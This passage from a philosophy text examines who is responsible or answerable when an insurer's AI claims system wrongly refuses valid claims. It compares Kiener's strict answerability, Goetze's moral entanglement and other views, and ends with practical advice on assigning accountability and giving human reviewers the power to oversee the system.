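The Completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide among people, so that one person's share grows only if another's shrinks. Michael Zimmerman rejected this picture, writing that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie" (quoted in Kiener 2024, *AI and Responsibility*). If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. Zimmerman's reason is that the presence of another wrongdoer is not an excuse, so it does not reduce either assassin's blame.

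Beckers's measure of degrees of responsibility also fits this view. It depends mainly on how much the person's act raised the probability of the harm, by that person's own estimate. If each assassin thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will shoot, each has raised the chance of death from 10% to 100%. Each is then responsible to a degree of at least 0.9, for a total of at least 1.8.

The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that a person's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution, and so covers only the part of the outcome that they caused. Kiener replies that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing it. If two assassins each fire a bullet and it takes both bullets to kill the victim, each assassin has partly caused a whole death, because there is no such thing as half a death.

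Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness by citing joint and several liability, a legal rule under which each of several defendants can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But this rule is evidence against the idea that blame divides like a pie, because two such defendants' shares of liability add up to 2, not 1. The law does limit compensation, since the family can recover its loss only once. People may be tempted to think that blame divides like a pie because compensation does.

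If blame does not divide in this way, the insurer's 0.16 is not a missing portion. Dropping only the Completeness axiom would still leave everyone in the loop with a share of 0.28 or less, which looks like too little, but that limit applies only if blame is divided into shares. If it isn't, what matters is whether each person had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame, and this may be true of several people, only one, or nobody.

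### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He means strict answerability rather than blame, so people can be responsible even if nobody is at fault. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type.

In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed. A small contribution may weaken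 the duty to answer but does not remove it. Someone who contributed nothing does not have to answer, even if a faulty backup system they had built would have caused the same crash a moment later.

This conclusion depends heavily on who has a duty to guard against the harm. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general duty of this kind, plus more specific duties from their role. That is plausible for Carol but less obvious for an accountant at the insurer who turned down a request for more reviewers without knowing what the reviewers did.

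Having many responsible people also creates a dilemma. If twenty people must answer to the family, nobody has the means to make them all do so, and picking out one or two would be arbitrary and unjust. A role chart can help, because the head of claims agreed to answer before anyone knew what would go wrong. Choosing the head of claims to answer first is therefore not arbitrary, and the other nineteen must still answer.

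Critics may object that requiring many people to explain a harm does not fill the gap left when nobody can be blamed for it. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible and somebody ought to be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap because nobody ought to be. He doubts that blame is also needed when everyone involved in a harm reliably answers for it, unless their answers reveal that somebody was at fault. On this view, the families in the valley, whose claims the model refused before the audit could catch the fault, have nobody to blame, but the vendor's engineers, the model-risk manager, the head of claims and the reviewers who confirmed the refusals all owe them an explanation.

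## Whether a person who fails the test may still be held to account

The families in the valley can demand explanations from several people even though nobody is to blame. It is less clear whether a named person who fails the tests can still be held to account. Suppose an insurer's head of claims cannot suspend the system without the chief operating officer's signature, and the finance department sets the reviewers' quota. The head of claims asked for an audit and for the power to suspend the system, but the company denied both requests. The system then refuses a valid claim, and the family asks who is accountable. The head of claims lacked both control and knowledge despite trying to get them, so they are not to blame for the refusal. But they are still marked A (for accountable) on the chart, and that assignment may have some force.

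### Treating the assignment as void

The simplest response is that the A has no force. A company that marks someone as accountable invites others to hold that person to account, which is unfair if the person had no opportunity to prevent the harm. The company also benefits, because the family is angry at the head of claims instead of the people who refused the audit.

The head of claims may have agreed to the A when they took the job, but agreement does not always make an arrangement fair. Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, mentions an employee who accepts the blame for a boss's failures because of threats or servile loyalty. The employee has taken responsibility, but inappropriately. A manager who accepts an A because they would otherwise lose their job is in a milder version of the same position.

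This view gains support from Vranas (2007), who argues in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* that people have an obligation to do something only if they have both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Vranas reasons that obligations correspond to reasons for action, that people have reasons only for actions they could perform, and that they could perform an action only if they have the ability and the opportunity. The head of claims may have known how to suspend a system, but the company gave them no opportunity to do so. If Vranas is right, they had no duty to suspend it, and the chart was wrong to list one.

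However, voiding the A altogether would leave the family without the one person whose name they have. It would also reward bad charts, because a manager could avoid awkward questions by holding an A with no power attached, and an executive could arrange this to protect a friend.

A defender of this view can reply that only part of the assignment is void, much as a court can strike out an unfair term and uphold the rest of a contract. The A cannot justify blaming the head of claims for the refusal. But the head of claims could still tell the board that the audit had not happened, keep a record of the requests, and write to the family. Vranas's principle does not remove these duties, because the head of claims had the opportunity to perform them. This seems right, though it needs an explanation of why the head of claims should owe the family anything.

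### Answering without being at fault

Kiener's strict answerability offers a way to hold someone to account who fails the test. In the main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Williams used the case to describe a special kind of regret that the driver should feel. Kiener argues that the driver must also answer to the child's parents if they ask, because he caused the death and, like all drivers, had a duty to guard against accidents. The answer might be only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to hear this from the driver even if they already know it.

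The argument starts from John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something does not disappear when a person fails to do it. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's reasons for protecting pedestrians still apply after the accident, so he should now do the next best thing. He would disrespect the parents if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and he avoids this by answering them.

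Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. A critic could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents and still deny that they have a right to demand it. But Kiener's view requires fairly little of the driver. Under strict liability in law, people can be punished or made to pay however careful they were, whereas on Kiener's view people who took proper care are not to blame.

Baum and colleagues, who adopt Kiener's view, list the replies an answerable person can give. The person can offer a justification, showing that there was no fault, for example because the company had good reason to accept the known error rate. They can offer an excuse, admitting a fault but explaining why blaming them would be unfair, for example because the company refused an audit. They can also reply that the harm lay outside their role, or that their conduct did not cause it. If none of these replies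 is true, they can only acknowledge the harm or apologise, and they remain open to blame.

Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) responds to the objection that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. The objection has some appeal if, as Hubbs's *Answerability without Answers* (2013) describes it, answering for an act means giving reasons that at least purport to justify it, since nobody has reasons for an accident. But the driver can give reasons for his speed and for setting out that day, and those are the reasons the parents would want to know.

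The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. In his view, people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and this driver can look back on his decisions and find nothing to change. Shoemaker adds that people can answer for a harm only if they had access to the reasons against what they did, which requires an opportunity to respond to them at the time. The driver had no such opportunity because he could not foresee the accident.

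Kiener agrees that answering requires an opportunity but holds that the opportunity can come earlier. The driver could have his brakes serviced, sleep before a long journey and slow down near schools. These precautions are meant to avoid hitting people, so a driver who takes them is responding to the reasons against the accident, even if he cannot foresee this particular one. Similarly, a head of claims who sends every burst-pipe claim to a specialist responds to the reasons against wrongly refusing families, including families whose files the head of claims will never see.

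This reply works only for people who had a chance to take precautions. Suppose a manager becomes head of claims on Monday, and the refusal went out the previous Friday. Kiener requires that a person caused or contributed to the harm, and this manager did neither. The harder case is a manager who has been in the post for a year, signs off the desk's work every week, and cannot change it. They have contributed to the refusals. Baum and colleagues hold that a duty to guard against harm comes with a role and does not depend on a contract. But if holding the role were enough, a company could make anyone answerable by giving them a title.

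According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener replies to Shoemaker that anyone who has a duty to guard against a harm has also had an opportunity to take precautions against it. So a person who had no such opportunity had no such duty, which Vranas's principle also implies. Kiener treats causation and duty together as sufficient for answerability, so this person might still owe an answer for some other reason. But Kiener's reason for holding them answerable does not apply.

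A manager who fails the test can still tell the family what happened. Kiener distinguishes answering from the detached report of an eyewitness, and the manager would be giving a report. An insurer that presents this report as an accountable person's answer misleads the family.

Few managers are completely powerless. The head of claims had a small chance to take precautions and used it by asking for an audit in the spring. They therefore owe the family a short answer, which is that they asked and the finance director refused. That may be more useful than an apology, because the family then knows whom to question next.

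### Taking responsibility for what one did not control

People sometimes take responsibility for harm they neither caused nor could have prevented, and others may think badly of them if they don't. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, check whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what it is to be a parent.

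Goetze uses the term "moral entanglement" for the parents' connection to what the child did. It exists when someone's identity or agency is so bound up with the behaviour of another person, a group or a machine that it is unclear where their own agency ends. Entanglement comes in degrees. In one of Goetze's examples, Celia feels obliged to protest and give money when her country wages an unjust war, though she did not vote for the party in power. If she had lived abroad for years and kept few ties to the country, she might owe nothing. At the insurer, a manager who designed the claims desk is more entangled with its refusals than a colleague covering for a fortnight.

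Goetze applies the idea mainly to the people who develop AI systems. They choose the training data, adjust the model's settings and decide when training is complete, so their intentions shape the system's behaviour even when they cannot predict it. They are also often best placed to anticipate harm and correct it. Goetze concludes that they should explain what happened, try to make amends and perhaps change the system, even if nobody is to blame. On this view, the vendor's engineers owe the refused family an explanation and an attempt to make amends, even though they had no letter on the original chart.

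David Enoch, whose work Goetze builds on, thinks people in such cases have a duty to *make themselves* responsible by an act of will. Goetze thinks this step is often unnecessary. If a father reacts to his daughter's armed robbery exactly as a stranger would, he does wrong by offering the victims no apology or help. It adds nothing to say that he also failed to take on a duty to apologize or help.

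Enoch replies with a version of the lorry case in which the child survives. One driver never visits the hospital, and another visits once and never returns. Enoch says that only the second has taken responsibility and then failed to live up to it. Goetze can also explain the difference, because the first driver neglects all of his obligations and the second neglects only some. If Enoch is right, the moment when a manager agrees to be named accountable matters a great deal. If Goetze is right, a manager can have many of the same obligations without ever agreeing to it.

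Kiener has also argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that it doesn't have to, because several people usually owe an answer already. Someone who declares responsibility gives others permission to question them first, so singling them out is not unjust. In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) develops this into a theory of taking responsibility as a power to change what people owe one another. A declaration made under threat of dismissal would presumably give no such permission.

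An obvious objection to entanglement is that guilt does not pass from one person to another. Blomberg quotes Joel Feinberg's remark that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". Feinberg also discussed communities in which a whole family or clan is held liable for one member's wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that this practice can keep a group together where people depend on one another to survive, but elsewhere it conflicts with the ideal of individual responsibility.

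Goetze can accept Feinberg's remark because the parents take on duties, such as apologising, and not the child's guilt. One person's conduct also fairly often changes another's moral position. Story argues in *Interpersonal Moral Luck and Normative Entanglement* that this often happens when people share responsibility, in ways they cannot control. For example, when a reviewer confirms a bad refusal, the head of claims may come to owe the family an apology.

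Goetze recognises that demands for this kind of responsibility can go too far, as when people expected all Muslims to answer for the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company could make a similarly excessive demand of its most conscientious manager. Entanglement also depends on how much a role matters to a person's identity, which seems to let off a manager who cares little about the job. Goetze partly answers this by saying that people with weaker ties may still have a duty to take on new obligations. Entanglement therefore helps explain why a decent head of claims would telephone the family, but an employer should not rely on it when deciding whom to name.

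### Naming someone so that they will act

So far the question has been what a named person owes after a harm, but an organisation may also name someone to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* calls this forward-looking responsibility. It discusses whether this responsibility should go to those most capable of preventing the harm, and whether fairness should limit the choice.

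Before the insurer names anyone, each manager can assume somebody else is watching the error rate. Once the head of claims knows the board will ask them about it, they have a reason to order an audit and demand the power to suspend the system. On this view, the insurer can name them before they have control and knowledge, because naming them is a way to get them to obtain both. Simons's managers, who have to win help from other departments, are in a similar position.

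This can work if the person can bargain, refuse or escalate. A candidate can bargain by making acceptance conditional on an audit. Someone already in the post can refuse to approve a new version of the model until the tests are finished, or escalate the matter to a board that must reply in writing. Each option depends on the company having something to lose by saying no. A candidate with other offers is in a much stronger position than a reviewer the company could replace within a week.

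Even the strongest bargaining position cannot overcome some obstacles. If the insurer makes each reviewer accountable for all 300 of their daily files, and a real check takes ten minutes, each reviewer would need 50 hours a day. A person can also be named accountable too late. A head of claims who starts in January and gets the first audit in March has had a reason to find the fault for two months but no way to find it.

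Holding someone accountable for errors they cannot prevent can even make things worse. Suppose the board judges an insurer's head of claims by the number of wrong decisions that come to light. A head of claims who cannot reduce the 60 errors the system makes each day can still reduce the number found by not looking. Being named accountable then gives them a reason to stay ignorant. The insurer can avoid this by judging them on whether they measure and report errors, at least until they have the power to prevent errors.

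Goetze asks whether it is fair to make professionals accountable for harm they are not to blame for. Choosing them may seem unfair if the only reason is that they are well placed to act. This is less of a problem when an employer is only assigning a task, since employers can ask people to run an audit without showing that they deserve to. The unfairness begins when the company treats harm that happened before the audit as the new manager's fault.

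Goetze also points out that blame has practical purposes, such as getting people to recognise the reasons they ignored and to do better next time. Blaming a manager who ignored nothing and has no power to do better serves neither purpose. A company that names someone as accountable before they have the necessary power should therefore set a date by which they will have it, and the executive who appointed them should answer for the AI-assisted decisions until then.

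### Whoever drew the chart

The head of claims did not set the quota or refuse the audit, and the people who did may well meet both conditions for blame. Schmitz and Bryson, writing about public bodies, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat an AI system as a moral agent. They argue that people create ethics sinks through decisions about the technology and the institution, and that using AI does not make them inevitable. They want to make any design that allows ethics sinks look plainly negligent.

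The claims desk has a similar fault, which doesn't depend on anyone there believing that the model is a moral agent. Its executives knew that 1,200 claims arrived each day and that they employed four reviewers. Timing a few careful checks would have shown them that the team could review only 168 claims a day.

The insurer should also answer to the family. Duff's *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* describes responsibility as a relation in which some person or body holds somebody responsible for something within a social practice. The head of claims answers mainly to the board, whereas the family's contract is with the insurer. The insurer can reopen and pay the claim, and will still exist after the head of claims has resigned.

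The company's answer may protect everyone in the company from blame. A letter saying that "the company regrets" the refusal names nobody who could have prevented it, and the money comes from shareholders, who knew nothing about it. It isn't always fair to blame whoever drew the chart either, since that person may be a junior project officer who copied a template and had never heard of the quota.

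Investigators can deal with both problems by applying the same tests to the people behind the chart. The project officer would fail them. An executive who approved the chart while knowing the volume of claims would probably pass. Sometimes nobody will pass, because one executive knew about the quota, another about the model and a third about the missing audit. Even then, the company still owes the family an explanation and their money. Once the investigation has combined these facts, the executives can no longer plead ignorance, and anyone who has the power to change the arrangement but leaves it in place can be blamed for what happens next.

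### What to do about the role

Each of these views leads to different advice about a head of claims who fails the tests.

| View | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|
| The assignment is void as a basis for blame | Equip the head of claims, or give the A to someone who already has the power and knowledge |
| The head of claims owes an answer without fault | Make them answer for whole batches, since their precautions affect the whole desk, and give them records from which to answer |
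| People can be entangled with what they did not control | Ask everyone who shaped the system, including the vendor's engineers, to help put the harm right |
| Naming gives a reason to act | Let the head of claims bargain for staff, an audit or fewer decisions before they accept |
| The company and the chart's authors should answer | Move the role up to whoever sets the quota, and compensate the family |

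Most of this advice is compatible, so the insurer can follow several rows at once. If it can do only one thing, the natural first step is usually to give the head of claims an audit and the power to suspend the system, because these cost little compared with 25 more reviewers.

Giving the reviewers better training and tools is less promising. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can raise the volume at which review breaks down but cannot remove the limit. If new software halved the time a real check takes, the four reviewers could check 336 files a day instead of 168, which is still little more than a quarter of the total.

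Moving the A up to someone with the power to act can separate power from knowledge again. A chief operating officer who takes over the A for suspending the system needs to see the weekly error rate for each type of claim. Otherwise the officer could stop a fault but would not know that there is one.

The insurer can reduce the number of decisions that need a person, even though it cannot reduce the number of pipes that burst. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or where errors are costly. A mistaken payment costs the insurer some money, while a mistaken refusal can lead to a family losing its home. Suppose the system recommends refusing 240 of the day's 1,200 claims. Checking them would take 40 hours, a day's work for six reviewers, so the insurer could hire two more people and have a person read every refusal. The reviewers would still miss some errors,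 but a person would have read the file before any claim was refused.

Giving someone an A for whole batches is fair only if that person can reopen a batch. Suppose the head of claims finds that the system has wrongly refused 60 burst-pipe claims a day for 20 working days. Rechecking those 1,200 files would take 200 hours, more than a week of the whole team's time. A head of claims who does not have that time, or cannot reverse the refusals, can only explain them to the families, not correct them.

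If none of these remedies is possible, the insurer should not use the system for these decisions. Baum and colleagues treat deciding whether to deploy as part of the overseer's duty, because a person who must guard against a harm should hold back a system that nobody can oversee. Schmitz and Bryson similarly ask public bodies to make sure staff can verify that an AI system is working correctly.

The best argument for keeping the system is that people working without it might do worse. In one of the earlier examples, unaided reviewers were wrong twice as often as the model. Withdrawing it would also leave four people with 1,200 claims to decide each day, so the insurer would have to hire more staff first or make families wait. These are serious problems that could justify using an imperfect system. But an insurer that has refused to pay for an audit does not know whether its system is better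 than its reviewers, so it cannot rely on this argument.
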